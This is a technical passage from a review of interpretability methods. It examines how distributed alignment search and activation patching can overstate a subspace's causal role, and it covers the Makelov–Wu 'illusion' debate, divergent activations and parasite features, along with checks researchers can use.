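| Whole state | (4, 3) | 1 | 1 |

The first entry has a recovery of 300 per cent, but replacing the whole state moves the output by only 1, because the network always computes the two entries together. Ranking parts by effect size would place the first entry above the state that contains it as a location for the city.

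The second entry may carry another attribute, such as the landmark's age, that happens to make "Paris" less likely. The excess is then harmless, because a specific patch is supposed to leave that attribute behind. But the same excess can appear when there is no second attribute. In an example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, the input changes only the first entry, so Δ = (1, 0), and the gradient is (1, 1). Whole-state patching has an effect of 1, while patching along the direction halfway between Δ and the gradient, about (0.92, 0.38), has an effect of 1.207. The extra 0.207 arises because this patch moves the second entry by 0.354, although that entry is the same in both runs. The remaining direction has a negative effect only because it moves the second entry back.

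In the standard pairs for subject–verb agreement, the noun changes as well as its number, as when "minister" replaces "senators". If the change of noun were reducing the whole-state effect, the amount by which the DAS effect exceeds it should disappear in pairs that change only the number. But on those pairs DAS still reached a median of 1.20 to 2.14 times the whole-state effect, depending on the model, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 times on the standard pairs. Changing only the noun moved the output by 0.00 on average. These results rule out the change of noun as the cause of the excess, but not some other property that always accompanies plural forms.

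The largest effect that any single direction can have on one pair is

½ (w·Δ + |w| |Δ|)

where |w| and |Δ| are the lengths of the two vectors. In the table's example this is ½ (1 + √26), or about 3.05, so the first entry is already close to the maximum. Divided by the whole-state effect, the formula depends only on the angle θ between the gradient and the change:

maximum / whole = ½ (1 + 1 / cos θ)

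At 0°, patching a single direction cannot have a larger effect than patching the whole change. As the angle approaches 90°, most of the change has no influence on the output, and the effect of a single direction can exceed that of the whole by an unlimited amount. The invented example's angle of 78.7° is not extreme. For tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° just before the output, which allows a single direction to have at most about 3.3 times the effect of the whole. The maximum effects they predicted from the angle were within a median of 2.1 to 5.6 per cent of the largest they could find, depending on the model.

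### How the training objective changes the excess

The network limits how large an effect a direction can have, and how close DAS gets to that limit depends on the loss. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the source answer becomes more probable, so until that probability is close to 1, it favours directions with a larger effect than patching the whole state. A loss with a target, such as the squared difference between the direction's effect and the whole-state effect, penalises overshooting as much as falling short.

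Tanyel and Ayvaz compared losses at the output of the last layer, at the final position. Patching the whole state there always gives a recovery of exactly 1, so any higher recovery must be excess. The comparison covered 14 models, ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and 1,168 combinations of model and task.

| Loss used to train DAS | Effect relative to whole-state patching |
|---|---|
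| Cross-entropy | 1.64 to 3.00 times (range of the models' medians) |
| Divergence from the source run's next-token probabilities | 0.91 to 1.06 times (range of the models' medians) |
| Squared error aimed at the whole-state effect | 3.0% away from it (median) |

The directions had the same random starting points, so the choice of loss accounts for the difference. With cross-entropy, DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole activation in 1,103 of the 1,168 combinations. In most of the clear exceptions, the original answer was already very improbable, so lowering its probability further would barely have reduced the loss. In three model families, the excess was larger in bigger models. From the smallest to the largest of three sizes, the effect of cross-entropy DAS grew by a median of 16 to 29 per cent relative to that of patching the whole activation.

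Testing on new prompts doesn't remove the excess, because the learned direction overshoots on those as well. In the IOI task with two names, cross-entropy DAS still had a larger effect than patching the whole activation on sentence templates absent from its training data, in all 13 models tested. Raising the rank rarely removes the excess either, since nearly every combination with an excess at rank 1 also had one at higher ranks.

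Whole-state patching at one position inside the network usually produces only part of the full effect, so researchers have to measure the reference at each site. Tanyel and Ayvaz did this at 18,221 sites in six small models. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them, by a median of 14 per cent of the effect of replacing the entire prompt. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when the researchers also patched a second region of the same layer. These effects were mostly small, with a median of 4 per cent.

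Much of this excess depends on attention. A learned direction can make later positions attend more to the patched position, even when whole-state patching leaves that attention unchanged. When the researchers held all later attention weights at their original values, 58 per cent of the total excess disappeared, while whole-state patching kept 90 per cent of its effect. A separate dispute concerns whether such dormant pathways count as part of the network's own mechanism.

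The choice of target also matters more inside the network. When a subspace was trained with squared error to match the effect of replacing the entire prompt, patching it still overshot the effect of patching the whole state at that site, by a median of 9 per cent of the entire-prompt effect. When the target was the site's own whole-state effect, the result was close to that target. The difference between average activations, which involves no training, also came close.

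However, a loss that targets the whole-state effect sets how large the effect should be, so the size of the effect is no longer evidence for anything. The evidence has to come from other measurements, such as isolation.

### Published scores and a reporting check

*CausalGym*, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, ranks methods by how far their patches move the output. In its published results, DAS scores a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as whole-state patching, depending on model size. The benchmark also reports selectivity, which subtracts the score on a control task, as Hewitt and Liang do for probes. But Tanyel and Ayvaz found DAS more selective than whole-state patching on the median task at only the two smallest of nine model sizes.

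IIA reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. When both patches give the right answer on every pair, both score 1, even if one overshoots. But when whole-state patching fails on some pairs, a patch with a stronger effect can score higher by getting some of those pairs right. At 8,800 of the 16,489 sites inside the network where DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching, its accuracy was also significantly higher. The median accuracies at those sites were 0.33 for DAS and 0.16 for whole-state patching.

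Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for reporting any learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, alone and together with one other region of the same layer. Choose the stronger version on the training pairs and measure it on the test pairs.
2. Report the learned effect divided by this reference, with a confidence interval. If the interval lies above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
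3. If the reference isn't clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

In each case, the check also repeats the learned patch with attention held fixed. The whole check needs at most five patched runs per pair and no gradients. The paper's example below uses DAS directions that change the sentiment of a film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B. An effect of 1 equals the effect of replacing the entire review.

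| Site | Learned effect | Whole-state reference | Ratio | Learned effect with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Last layer, final position | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | About 0 | | 0.006 |

Ranked by the reference, "sweet" at layer 8 is a better location for sentiment than "cherished" at layer 10, but ranking by learned effect gives the opposite order. Almost all of the learned effect at "cherished" comes from changes in attention that whole-state patching doesn't cause.

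A ratio near 1 shows only that the effect has a plausible size; the direction may still carry something that accompanies sentiment rather than sentiment itself. A ratio below 1 isn't evidence against a direction, because the reference may include the contribution of a second region. The sum rule assumes that the parts are orthogonal, so it may not hold for SAE features, but whole-state patching still works as a reference for them.

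The rule also applies to off-target outputs, so a patch with fewer dimensions can disturb them more. Suppose an off-target output has the gradient (2, −3) in the two-entry example. Patching the whole state changes it by 2 × 3 − 3 × 2 = 0, but patching only the first entry changes it by 6, twice the change in the target. A researcher can find such cases by running the subspace, whole-state and complement patches on the off-target prompts and reporting all three effects for each output.

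## Whether a specific subspace implements the concept

Suppose that patching a direction from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum prompt changes the answer from Rome to Paris without changing any off-target output, and that the same happens for every pair of landmarks tested. The direction then controls the answer specifically, but the network may not use it to choose a city without a patch.

To implement a concept, a subspace must meet two requirements when the network runs without intervention. Its value must depend on the concept, so that it differs between landmarks in Rome and landmarks in Paris. Later layers must then use that value as hypothesized, here to choose the city. Patching doesn't test these requirements separately. A successful patch shows that some component of the subspace differs between the prompts and that some component affects the answer, but these can be different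 components.

### Implementation as causal abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a formal account of what it takes to implement an algorithm. They treat both the network and the hypothesised algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others, and an intervention overrides some of the rules. The network L matches the algorithm H if, for every allowed intervention i,

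τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

Here ω(i) is the intervention on the algorithm that corresponds to i, and τ maps the network's numbers to values of the algorithm's variables. In the landmark example, i is a patch, ω(i) sets the variable "city" to Paris, and the network and the algorithm should both output "Paris". IIA estimates how often their outputs agree.

The translation can first rewrite the activations in new coordinates, for instance by rotating them, and then group the coordinates into variables. Some rewriting is usually necessary. Geiger and colleagues discuss a task in which the network receives two pairs of objects and must output whether both pairs have the same relation (same or different). The obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. Trained networks fit this algorithm only after a rotation, because they spread each variable over many neurons.

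Another of their examples shows that too much freedom causes trouble. One circuit computes whether the first pair matches but never uses the result. A second variable computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies it. A researcher can define a new variable that records whether these two variables agree. Its value is always whether the *second* pair matches, so in the new coordinates the circuit appears to check each pair and compare the results. But to change "the first pair matches" in these coordinates, the researcher has to replace the rule for the final answer with one that depends only on the second pair, so the intervention supplies much of the mechanism it is supposed to reveal.

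Geiger and colleagues ask whether such a circuit really implements the algorithm, and describe a sense in which it does represent the first pair's relation. They define implementation relative to a class of allowed translations, so a claim about implementation is incomplete unless the researcher specifies the class.

They also use three criteria to decide whether a part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. For example, if a network mistakes the Arc de Triomphe for the Arch of Constantine, the subspace for the city should encode Rome, and the network should answer "Rome" because of it.

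### A direction that works only when patched

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a direction can pass a patching test when it meets only the first requirement. Its value differs between the prompts, but in ordinary runs later layers don't use that difference. They combine two directions of length 1 at right angles:

- c differs between the two prompts, but later computation ignores it. If M is the matrix that the network applies next, Mc = 0.
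- s can change the output, but has the same value on both prompts, so s·Δ = 0, where Δ is again the source activation minus the base activation.

The direction halfway between them is d = (c + s)/√2. Because s·Δ is zero, d·Δ = (c·Δ)/√2, and patching along d adds

(d·Δ)d = ½(c·Δ)(c + s)

Multiplying by M removes the c component and leaves ½(c·Δ)Ms. The change therefore has an effect only through s, with a size set by c·Δ. In the network's ordinary runs, c has no effect and the activations don't vary along s.

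Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. It computes three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The table shows what happens when activations from a run on x = 5 are patched into a run on x = 1.

| Patch | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
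| Complement of that direction | (3, −2, 5) | 1 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching the combined direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state, and patching its complement has no effect. By the comparisons in the previous section, the combined direction would count as a subspace that carries the whole effect. Its specificity would also be perfect if the network's other outputs didn't depend on these three values. But h₂ is zero on every input, so the network never copies anything through it.

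### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for such directions in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. According to earlier work, heads in layers 7 and 8 encode whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence, and heads in later layers use this information to copy the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. It is a good place to look for a false positive because its 3,072 internal activations pass through a matrix with only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect downstream.

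One DAS direction was trained on the MLP's activations and another on the residual stream after layer 8, and both were tested with new names and sentence templates. The effect of each patch was measured as the percentage by which it reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. At 100 per cent the names are tied on average, and at 200 per cent the wrong name leads by as much as the right name did before the patch.

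| Patch | MLP, reduction | MLP, IIA | Residual stream, reduction | Residual stream, IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its readable part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its unreadable part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Whole state | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The readable part is what remains after removing everything the next matrix maps to zero. In the residual stream, every direction is readable by at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues instead used the part that three of the name-copying heads can read.

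Most of the MLP direction's effect disappears when its unreadable part is removed, and patching the whole MLP state slightly strengthens the original answer. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect, although that effect is inflated, as is typical of DAS. This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects where the name-copying heads attend, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads that produce the position signal also write to it. These connections to the heads are much better evidence that the direction implements the concept than the size of its effect is.

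In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so such a direction probably doesn't show what the MLP learned.

Makelov and colleagues expect the same problem in any MLP block between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The block receives the signal as part of its input, so some direction in its activations will correlate with the concept. Its output matrix can write to the direction that the later component reads, so another direction in its activations will have the right effect on that component. DAS only has to combine these two directions. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that every MLP block between the two components takes part in the computation.

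They found the pattern again in GPT-2 XL, when they trained directions to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also showed that a ROME edit, which changes a fact by adjusting one MLP matrix, is roughly equivalent to an intervention on one direction in layers 20 to 35. Without the unreadable part of that direction, the intervention barely raised the probability of the new answer. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

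### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that earlier layers determine the directions along which activations vary, and that nothing forces these to be at right angles to the directions the later weights ignore. Even a faithful representation will therefore usually have a component that the later weights ignore.

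Their example is h₃ in the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the input. The output depends on the hidden values through the weights (0, 2, 1), so the part of h₃ that affects the output is its projection onto that direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this part moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect, so h₃ would count as an illusion.

This result depends on whether the shortened vector is rescaled to length 1. Wu and colleagues used it as it stands, whereas Makelov and colleagues patch along the subspace it spans, which requires rescaling. Rescaling restores the full effect of h₃. (According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling should make the loss larger, but the arithmetic gives the opposite.) Rescaling also restores the full effect of the false direction, because a network with one output has only one readable direction. Without rescaling, the false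 direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, twice as much as h₃. Neither version of the test can separate the two in this network. The test is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, which has up to 768 readable dimensions.

Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. An IIA of 4.2 per cent seems to them like a failure to find anything, and they warn that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage when nothing important has changed. For example, it falls by about 50 per cent if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. In the actual experiment, though, the average logit difference was about 3.5, which is equivalent to odds of 33 to 1. Reducing it by 46.7 per cent lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1, which is a real effect for one of several contributing components but rarely enough to change the answer.

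They also object that, for factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This test can support only the hypothesis that the patched model returns the source prompt's answer. Many directions will produce that result, and it would be more surprising if none did.

Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment and got nearly the same numbers, with an IIA of 70 per cent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent in the MLP. The two teams therefore agree about where DAS succeeds. They disagree about what the algebra means. The copying network's output can also be written as

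2h₂ + h₃ = (h₁ + h₂) + (h₂ − h₁) + h₃

which on any input x equals x − x + x. On this reading, the network carries its input in h₁ + h₂ and in h₃, and a third term cancels one of the copies. The patch along the "false" direction simply replaces the first x. Wu and colleagues regard this as a second valid description of the same network. Makelov and colleagues accept that the false direction looks faithful in rotated coordinates, but argue that in a real transformer the rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with those of other components, which do recognisably different jobs. They also think it unlikely that strong signals cancel almost exactly in one MLP after another.

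The dispute is about whether the boundaries between components should constrain an explanation. The random-weight result favours Makelov and colleagues, because a direction that exists regardless of what the MLP has learned can't be evidence of what it learned. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

### Activations that the network never produces

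The patched state (3, 2, 1) in the copying network doesn't occur on any input, because h₂ is always zero. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies how often interventions produce such states and when this matters.

Some departure from the natural range is almost unavoidable. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc at a distance of 1.41r from the origin. Grant and colleagues prove that, for every shape except a box aligned with the axes, patching coordinates between enough pairs of points produces a point outside the shape. They also measured the departure from natural activations for three common methods: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing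 activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and using a version of DAS that learns the size of its subspace. In each case, the changed activations were further from the natural ones than the natural ones were from each other.

A departure is harmless to most claims if later computation ignores it. Patching h₃ in the copying network gives (1, 0, 5), which is also unnatural, but only because h₁ no longer matches h₃, and nothing reads h₁. A departure is harmful if it activates a pathway that is silent in ordinary runs. Grant and colleagues built a small example with three units whose sum is the score for class A. A score above zero means A, and each class has two typical inputs. They added the difference between the class averages to the class B inputs:

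| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, plus difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, plus difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both interventions produce the intended class, but the first does so through unit 3, which no natural input activates. Side effects may also appear only in some contexts, and an off-target test that omits those contexts would miss them. In an extended version of the network, unit 3 and a context signal both count towards a class C. When that signal is 0.9, the network still classifies natural A inputs as A, but it classifies the input changed by the first intervention as C.

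To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS for moving an activation away from the average of natural activations that have the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to the natural ones without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task, directions trained with the penalty alone transferred better to classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues stress that smaller departures reduce the risk of a hidden pathway but don't remove it, and that they have no general method for deciding which departures are harmful.

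### When the map is too flexible

DAS rotates the activations before choosing which coordinates to patch. Since networks may encode some concepts nonlinearly, researchers have also tried more flexible maps than rotations. In 2025, Denis Sutter and three co-authors proved that if the map can be any reversible function, a researcher can match any network that meets certain assumptions to any algorithm.

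Suppose the map is a lookup table that gives every activation a label with two parts, the value of the hypothesised variable and a remainder. A patch changes the first part and looks up the activation with the new label. The researcher can choose which activation has each label, so they can assign labels that no prompt produces to activations that lead to the answers the algorithm predicts. If the network gives different prompts different activations and can produce all the answers, every patch will succeed because of how the map was constructed.

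Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that even a linear map can make a concept appear to control behavior that it doesn't control. They open with a deliberately absurd hypothesis, that a model chooses between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject is a man or a woman. No competent model of English does this, but such a model will probably have one direction, c, that separates masculine from feminine subjects, and another, s, that makes plural verbs more likely. A linear map that links c to s makes gender appear to control the verb. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

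Unlike in the counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, neither direction has to be dead or dormant. The model may use c to choose between "he" and "she" and s to make verbs agree with plural subjects, but the two directions are unrelated in this task.

The two kinds of map differ in how strongly they can link the directions. Assume that c and s are at right angles and that s doesn't differ between the prompts. A patch along any single direction that mixes them moves the activation along s by at most half of the difference along c. An invertible linear map can instead add

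(c·Δ)(c + ks)

with k as large as the researcher likes, so even a small difference in gender can produce a large push towards the plural.

The push must be large enough to change the verb when the genders differ, but small enough to leave it unchanged when they match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two genders are at least 2 units apart along c and that activations lie between −5 and −4.5 along s. Values below −3 along s give a singular verb, and values above 3 give a plural one. Moving from −5 to 3 takes 8 units, so k must be at least 4. If subjects of the same gender differ by at most 0.25 along c, then with k = 4, swapping them moves the activation by at most 1 along s. Even the activation closest to −3 is 1.5 units away from it, so the verb stays singular. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map always exists under conditions of this kind, and they prove a similar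 result for rotations under stricter conditions.

### Gender, verbs and carrying the one

Their experiments used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activation and then applies a linear map to the first two coordinates. The patch replaces the first of the two resulting coordinates.

On Pythia-1B, this map made the subject's gender control the verb's number on held-out sentences. A plain rotation had a less consistent effect. The second task was more worrying because its hypothesis was plausible. *MIB* proposes that a model adding two-digit numbers has a variable for carrying the one. If a researcher patches "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B answers over 99 per cent of the sums correctly. Rotations had failed to find the carry variable in this model, but the more flexible map produced the predicted answers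 with high accuracy.

To see how, Sutter and colleagues moved activations to points all over the map's two-dimensional space and recorded the outputs. In both tasks, the prompts' activations separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. When they repeated the test on ordinary subject–verb agreement, which the model does perform, each prompt's activation already lay in the region that produced its own verb.

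They also ablated the two-dimensional subspace for the carry. Accuracy on addition was 98.8 per cent, compared with 99.1 per cent for the intact model and an average of 99.12 per cent when random subspaces were ablated. The model hardly needs the subspace to add, although accuracy was slightly lower than with random subspaces ablated. The subspace could contribute more in the intact model if backup components compensate for its removal. The result also doesn't rule out a carry variable, since the model may encode one nonlinearly.

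The carry direction could also be made to add or subtract numbers other than 10. This result matters most because no sensible algorithm for addition does that. If the same map can fit a false hypothesis as well as a plausible one, a good fit is only weak evidence for the plausible one.

The argument is weakest in its definition of a parasite feature, which requires two directions that are causally independent in the model. Sutter and colleagues define this independence only informally. It is clear for gender and verb number, but for two variables in the same arithmetic problem, a critic could respond, as Wu and colleagues did, that the map has found an unfamiliar but real description of the network.

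### Implementation without specificity

A subspace can also implement a concept and still get a poor specificity score. Suppose a network uses the same subspace to store a landmark's city when the prompt is about landmarks and a person's employer when the prompt is about people. On landmark prompts, the subspace implements the concept of the landmark's city because the network sets it according to the city and later layers use it to choose the city. Its specificity score is poor because ablating it also damages the employer task. Shared heads and MLP blocks can fail specificity tests for the same reason. A subspace can also fail if the researcher has listed the concept's consequences as off-target.

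Geiger and colleagues describe a case where no linear subspace would be specific. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols stored each symbol's identity as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude. If the same symbol appears first and third, the value along its direction might be 1.01, with 1 for the first position and 0.01 for the third. Patching that direction replaces the whole value, so it changes both positions, even though the network stores what is in each.

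Low specificity counts against the claim that a subspace carries *only* the concept, which is a stronger claim than that it implements it.

### Correlated concepts and rival subspaces

Even a subspace that the network uses may encode something other than the hypothesized concept. Suppose all the landmarks in a test are in capital cities. A subspace that encodes the country, followed by a step that names the capital, would give the same answers as one that encodes the city. Both hypotheses would have an IIA of 100 per cent.

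Adding landmarks in Marseille or Milan separates city from country, because patching only the country would still produce "Paris" or "Rome". But if 180 of 200 source landmarks are in capitals, a subspace that encodes only the country can still reach an IIA of 90 per cent. A measured IIA of 88 per cent would therefore be hard to interpret, while the score on the other 20 landmarks would distinguish the two possibilities. Off-target tests likewise can exclude a correlated concept only if someone has thought of it and found prompts where it differs from the intended one.

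The opposite problem is that several subspaces may have the same score. In the copying network, a direction d of length 1 has the full effect whenever

(2d₂ + d₃)(d₁ + d₃) = 1

Infinitely many directions satisfy this. They include h₃, the false direction, the readable direction (0, 2, 1)/√5 and the direction (1, 0, 1)/√2, along which the natural activations vary. IIA can't distinguish between them, even with more data from the same test. Only patching along the last one produces a natural state, (5, 0, 5).

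Two algorithms can also fit a network about equally well. For example, a network might compare pairs of objects correctly except for one pair of different objects that it treats as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network better than a simple algorithm that doesn't. Geiger and colleagues accept that, strictly, the network implements the version with the exception. They suggest that the simple algorithm may still be the better explanation if it predicts more, or if the larger system treats the exception as an error and tends to correct it.

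### Evidence for implementation

To claim that a subspace implements a concept, a researcher needs evidence from ordinary runs as well as from patches. The residual-stream direction for name position has more of this evidence than any other case in this section, because Makelov and colleagues identified both the heads that write to that direction and the heads that read from it.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
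|---|---|---|
| In unpatched runs, the part that later layers can read varies with the concept | A dormant direction that only the patch activates | Whether later layers use it for this task |
| Identified components write the concept to the subspace and others read it to produce the answer | An effect through an unrelated route | A correlated concept that takes the same route |
| Whole-state patching at the same site has a similar effect | An effect that the rest of the activation normally cancels | False directions like the one in the copying network |
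| Ablation in ordinary runs harms the task more than matched controls do | A subspace that can steer the answer but that the network doesn't need | Backups, which can hide a real contribution |
| Patched activations stay close to natural ones with the intended value | Many hidden pathways | Parasite features whose steering direction is normally active |
| The same kind of map fails on a hypothesis known to be false | A map that can fit anything | Whether the intended hypothesis is true |
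| Patches follow the concept where it differs from its correlates | The correlates tested | All the others |
| When the network makes a mistake, the subspace holds the mistaken value | A subspace that follows the facts about the input rather than the network's own reading of it | Whether the mistake began there or earlier |

The last test requires prompts that the network gets wrong without any intervention. If the network places the Pantheon in Paris, the subspace should hold Paris on that prompt, and patching in Rome from the Colosseum prompt should correct the answer. If the subspace already holds Rome while the network answers "Paris", the answer comes from outside the subspace.
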